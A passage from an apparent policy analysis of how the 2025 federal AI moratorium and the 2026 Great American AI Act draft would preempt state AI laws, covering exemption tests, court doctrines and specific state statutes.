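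Laws on automated decisions raise a different problem. Suppose a state forbids landlords to screen tenants with statistical scores based on their shopping habits. The law does not target AI, and a landlord could produce such a score with decades-old methods. But the bill counts this scoring as an automated decision system. Because the law regulates only such scores, the state would struggle to find a comparable system outside the definition that it treats in the same manner. The bill's text therefore probably does not protect the law, even though Obernolte's test would.

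Data centers are a less certain case. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argued that the House text would have prevented local efforts to limit AI data centers. That depends first on whether a data center is "hardware" that operates using AI or only a building that houses such hardware. If it does count as hardware, a county noise limit on all data centers would probably survive both tests, because the county could show that it treats AI data centers the same as those that host ordinary websites, but a limit on AI data centers alone would fail both. The group's warning is more persuasive for rules aimed at AI facilities than for ordinary zoning.

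All these cases depend on reading the text's conditions as separate routes to exemption. If a court read the "and" between them literally, the two tests would give different results even for Obernolte's own example, a ban on deceptive business practices.

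## Why critics said the exemption protected less, and how later drafts changed it

If courts had read "and" literally, the exemption would have protected little. Critics also raised problems that would have remained even if courts had accepted Obernolte's assurance that states could keep enforcing general consumer protection laws.

### AI uses with no equivalent

The comparable-functions test assumed that AI had non-AI counterparts. In Hendrix's collection of expert views, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, doubted that it always did. He pointed out that much of the excitement about AI comes from its doing things no earlier system could, such as realistic deepfakes, autonomous driving, facial recognition and the automated screening of thousands of job applicants. He expected courts to take years to decide how the moratorium applied to these uses.

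Whether an AI system had a comparable non-AI system would depend on how broadly a court described its function. Suppose an app produces a fake video of a well-known doctor endorsing a supplement, and the state sues the seller for false advertising. If the app's function is generating a lifelike video of a real person from a few photographs, no non-AI system is comparable. If its function is making misleading advertisements, ordinary editing software does the same thing, and the false advertising law treats both alike. The bill did not specify which description to use.

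The state could also argue that a law that applies to every advertiser in the same words cannot treat AI differently, so the lack of a comparison does not matter. The seller would reply that the text required a comparison and the state had not supplied one. The state has the better argument, because the seller's would give the newest uses of AI the most protection from fraud law, and none of the drafters said they wanted that. Still, even Neil Chilson, who supported the moratorium, acknowledged that there might be "some edge cases."

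For most of Brookman's examples, states had also passed laws aimed specifically at the technology. Those laws would usually not have qualified for the exemption because they singled out AI, whether or not a comparable system existed. His objection therefore matters most when a state applies an old, general law to a new use. Jake Karr of New York University also found the comparison "confusing and unhelpful" but thought the idea behind it was sound.

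### Automated decisions inside broader laws

The right to opt out of profiling, which Cantwell expected states to lose, is part of privacy laws that otherwise apply generally. The usual definition of profiling does not depend on AI, but it closely resembles the bill's definition of an automated decision system. If a lender scored applicants automatically, a state could probably still have enforced the applicants' right to see or delete their data, but not their right to refuse the scoring.

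The 17 states with this right also require companies to assess the risks of some of their data processing, and Cantwell expected the moratorium to block these assessments where they covered AI. The states had a stronger case for keeping this requirement because it applies to any processing that creates a heightened risk of harm. Profiling is only one example, so a state could point to other risky uses of data that it treats the same way.

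Supporters of the moratorium saw the loss of the opt-outs as intended. Thierer wrote in Hendrix's collection that the moratorium would "rightly limit" attempts to regulate AI through new rules on automated decisions. He and Cantwell roughly agreed on how the text would affect such rules but disagreed about whether that was desirable. But a consumer who heard only that privacy law was exempt would not have expected to lose the opt-out.

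### Harms that general law reaches late

A ban on fraud or discrimination is usually enforced after someone has been hurt, when the victim or the state sues. Many AI laws are meant to work earlier. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute defended laws that require companies to tell people when an algorithm affects a decision about their health care, job, housing or education. They also argued that some applications of AI "simply should not be allowed at all." Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of a rule requiring a person to review an AI-recommended treatment before a hospital carries it out. Malpractice law might compensate a patient injured by the treatment, but the review is meant to prevent the injury.

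The best reply is that the threat of liability changes what companies do beforehand. Thierer listed product defect law and the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, among the remedies that would survive. Karr noted that people had already had some success suing Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, under long-standing consumer protection, privacy and injury law. But he thought many state laws aimed at particular technologies were badly drafted and open to constitutional challenge.

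States could also have written some preventive rules in neutral terms. A legislature could require a doctor to approve every treatment plan, whether a person or an AI system drafted it. But a neutral rule may burden people who were causing no problem, and some rules have no neutral version. For example, a duty to publish a summary of training data makes sense only for systems that learn from data. The exemption would not have covered rules of that kind unless federal law imposed the same duty.

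### Which laws were at risk

In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties, including Utah's, wrote to Congress calling the moratorium "neither respectful to states nor responsible public policy." Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy quoted them in Hendrix's collection.

Utah's laws partly support both the attorneys general and Obernolte. The state requires certain businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI, and it bars companies that offer therapy chatbots from selling the personal information they collect. The sponsor of the disclosure law, a Republican state senator, said deceptive practices were already illegal and that his bill "just clarifies liability when AI is involved." The moratorium would still have let Utah sue under its ordinary law if a chatbot deceived a customer, as Obernolte said. But the state could not have enforced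 the disclosure requirement or the ban on selling chatbot users' data, because both apply specifically to AI.

The table classifies some other laws, most of them from Cantwell's summary, under the House-passed text. It uses the reading more favorable to the states, under which a law had to meet only one of conditions (i) and (ii).

| Law | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish information about training data | Barred | It applies only to developers of generative AI |
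| Bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities | Barred | They target software that recommends prices |
| Washington candidates' right to sue over AI-altered election material | Barred | It is a civil remedy specific to AI |
| General fraud law | Safe | It applies to every method of deceiving people |
| Criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes | Safe | The House exempted criminal penalties separately |
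| Washington's right to sue over fabricated intimate images | For a court | The law may cover fakes however someone made them |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act on copying voices | For a court | The law is neutral in wording but prompted by AI |
| Maryland's limits on the AI that state agencies may buy | For a court | A state may not be "regulating" when it chooses what to buy |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from unauthorized commercial use of their voices. Cantwell listed it among laws that "specifically call out AI" and thought the moratorium might block it. Bullock said it does not specifically mention AI, since it forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means. But legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copies much better. Whether the law is generally applicable depends on whether a court looks at its wording, its purpose or the companies it mainly affects,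 and Bullock expected courts to disagree.

Cantwell thought the moratorium would block Maryland's rules on buying commercial AI but not its rules on AI the state develops itself. Maryland could have answered that refusing to buy a product is not regulating it. A state's control over its own institutions also raises a constitutional question. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argued that Congress could not stop states from deciding how their own courts use AI.

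### How courts might have narrowed the bar

The presumption against preemption, which Frazier and Thierer thought might protect ordinary state law, could also have helped the states in these doubtful cases. When a statute has two plausible readings, a court applying the presumption prefers the one that displaces less state law. Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* (2025), which welcomed the House proposal, warned that courts have long been cautious about sweeping preemption in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection.

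A court could have read several of the moratorium's phrases in ways that would have helped a state that applied a general law to AI. It could have limited "regulating" to laws aimed at AI, defined "comparable functions" broadly enough to find a match for most AI systems, or treated the conditions joined by "and" as separate exemptions. None of these readings would have saved California's training-data law, because that law regulates AI under any plausible reading.

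It is unclear whether courts would have applied the presumption against preemption. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court said that when an express preemption clause can be read more than one way, judges should ordinarily choose the reading that disfavors preemption. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it applied no presumption and looked only at the wording, because the statute contained an express preemption clause. The moratorium expressly barred enforcing state law, so companies would have cited the 2016 case.

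Reason Foundation also cited *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, which makes Snapchat, over a design that allegedly encouraged reckless driving. A federal law protects online platforms from many suits over what their users post, but the court held that the law did not cover a claim about the product's own design. The decision is weaker support for the states because it concerned a different federal law, and the moratorium explicitly covered rules on design.

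### The Senate's versions

The Senate Commerce Committee released its own text on June 5, 2025. To meet the Byrd rule objection, it tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.5 billion federal fund for internet networks. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that states would have to comply to get money from the program, and Cantwell also described the moratorium as a condition of funding. Alvarez argued instead that this text mentioned the broadband money only in passing and would have bound even states that took none of it. By Alvarez's account, Cruz made the connection more explicit after the parliamentarian raised concerns, but the revision still seemed to put the whole fund at stake, not just the $500 million the bill would add.

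A state could have kept enforcing its AI laws under a true funding condition by giving up the money. But the condition did not clarify which laws were exempt in states that took the money. Alvarez also reported that the Senate version dropped the House's exemption for criminal law. Utah had recently expanded its definition of child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated images, and without the exemption the state might have been unable to enforce that change.

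Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act and laws against child sexual abuse material. She and Cruz agreed on a new text, which appeared on June 29 and cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It named laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness as examples of generally applicable laws. But it exempted them only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

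Arnold and Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, argued the same day that this condition would probably defeat the amendment's purpose. The ELVIS Act's burden looks disproportionate because AI companies would bear almost all of it. Arnold and Bullock read the condition as covering the whole list of laws, as a company might have argued, partly because a comma separated the two. They also thought a limit on burdens made little sense if it applied only to the common law, which is already general.

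Tennessee would have had a good argument that, if Congress named laws on voices as an example of what it was exempting, a court should hesitate to read the next phrase as removing most of them from the exemption. But the state would have had to make that argument in court. Arnold and Bullock thought any company facing enforcement could probably sue to stop it, and that some facial recognition and data protection laws might also lose their exemption.

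The new condition made Brookman's problem worse. The House test depended mainly on whether a law treated comparable systems alike, so a neutrally worded law had a reasonable chance of qualifying. Under the June text, the same law could fail because of who bore its costs. The more specific a harm was to AI, the more a law against it would burden AI companies, and the weaker its claim to the exemption would be.

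Blackburn then turned against her own compromise, saying the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, cautioned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to preemption and attributed the result to vague drafting and the effort to satisfy the reconciliation rules. Cruz promised to bring the idea back.

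### The 2026 draft

For his next attempt, Obernolte worked with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the moratorium. On June 4, 2026, they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Four other House members, two from each party, supported its release, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the largest of those developers to undergo outside audits.

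The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The bar no longer mentions AI systems or automated decision systems, so opt-outs from profiling and bans on rent-setting software would survive. It would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. It is stricter than the moratorium in one respect, because states could not "establish" such laws, whereas the moratorium would have let them pass laws and wait to enforce them.

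The savings clauses, which list what the bar does not affect, are also much simpler. One preserves any state law "of general applicability" and all existing common law remedies. Another preserves laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, including its sale and use. The draft drops the comparable-functions test, the limit on fees, and the condition about a law's primary purpose. It has no separate exemption for criminal law, but one is less necessary because most crimes involving AI concern its use.

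Obernolte and Trahan's 2026 draft still does not define general applicability, but the phrase matters less there. Under the 2025 moratorium, an ordinary fraud law might have needed the exemption to remain enforceable. In the 2026 draft, the word "specifically" keeps most general laws outside the ban. A court could read "general applicability" narrowly and still find that a fraud law does not specifically regulate the development of models.

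The uncertainty is now about where development ends and deployment begins. The bar would clearly cover a state law requiring safety tests during training. But a state that instead banned the sale of models that had not passed those tests could argue that it was regulating sales, even though developers would have to do the same work. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the clause on deployment "somewhat opaque" and noted that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating."

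Readers disagreed about which laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office said it would preempt California's training-data law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On that reading, both the moratorium and the draft would have blocked the law. The newspaper also reported that a new Illinois bill on the largest models would survive. But Bullock said that even those who read the clause narrowly thought it would displace the Illinois measure and similar laws in California and New York, and he doubted that courts would limit it to those laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could preempt several state laws on developers.

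Bullock considered the federal safety rules the best yet proposed but thought the preemption clause made the draft harmful on balance. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. That overstates the loss, because states could still regulate how companies offer and use AI, but they would lose rules on how companies train their models, including any meant to protect children. Members of both parties also opposed the draft. Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu, had rejected the draft as a basis for talks.

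On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, a narrower subject than all model development. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

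Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version does not preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Obernolte had not formally joined the bill, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
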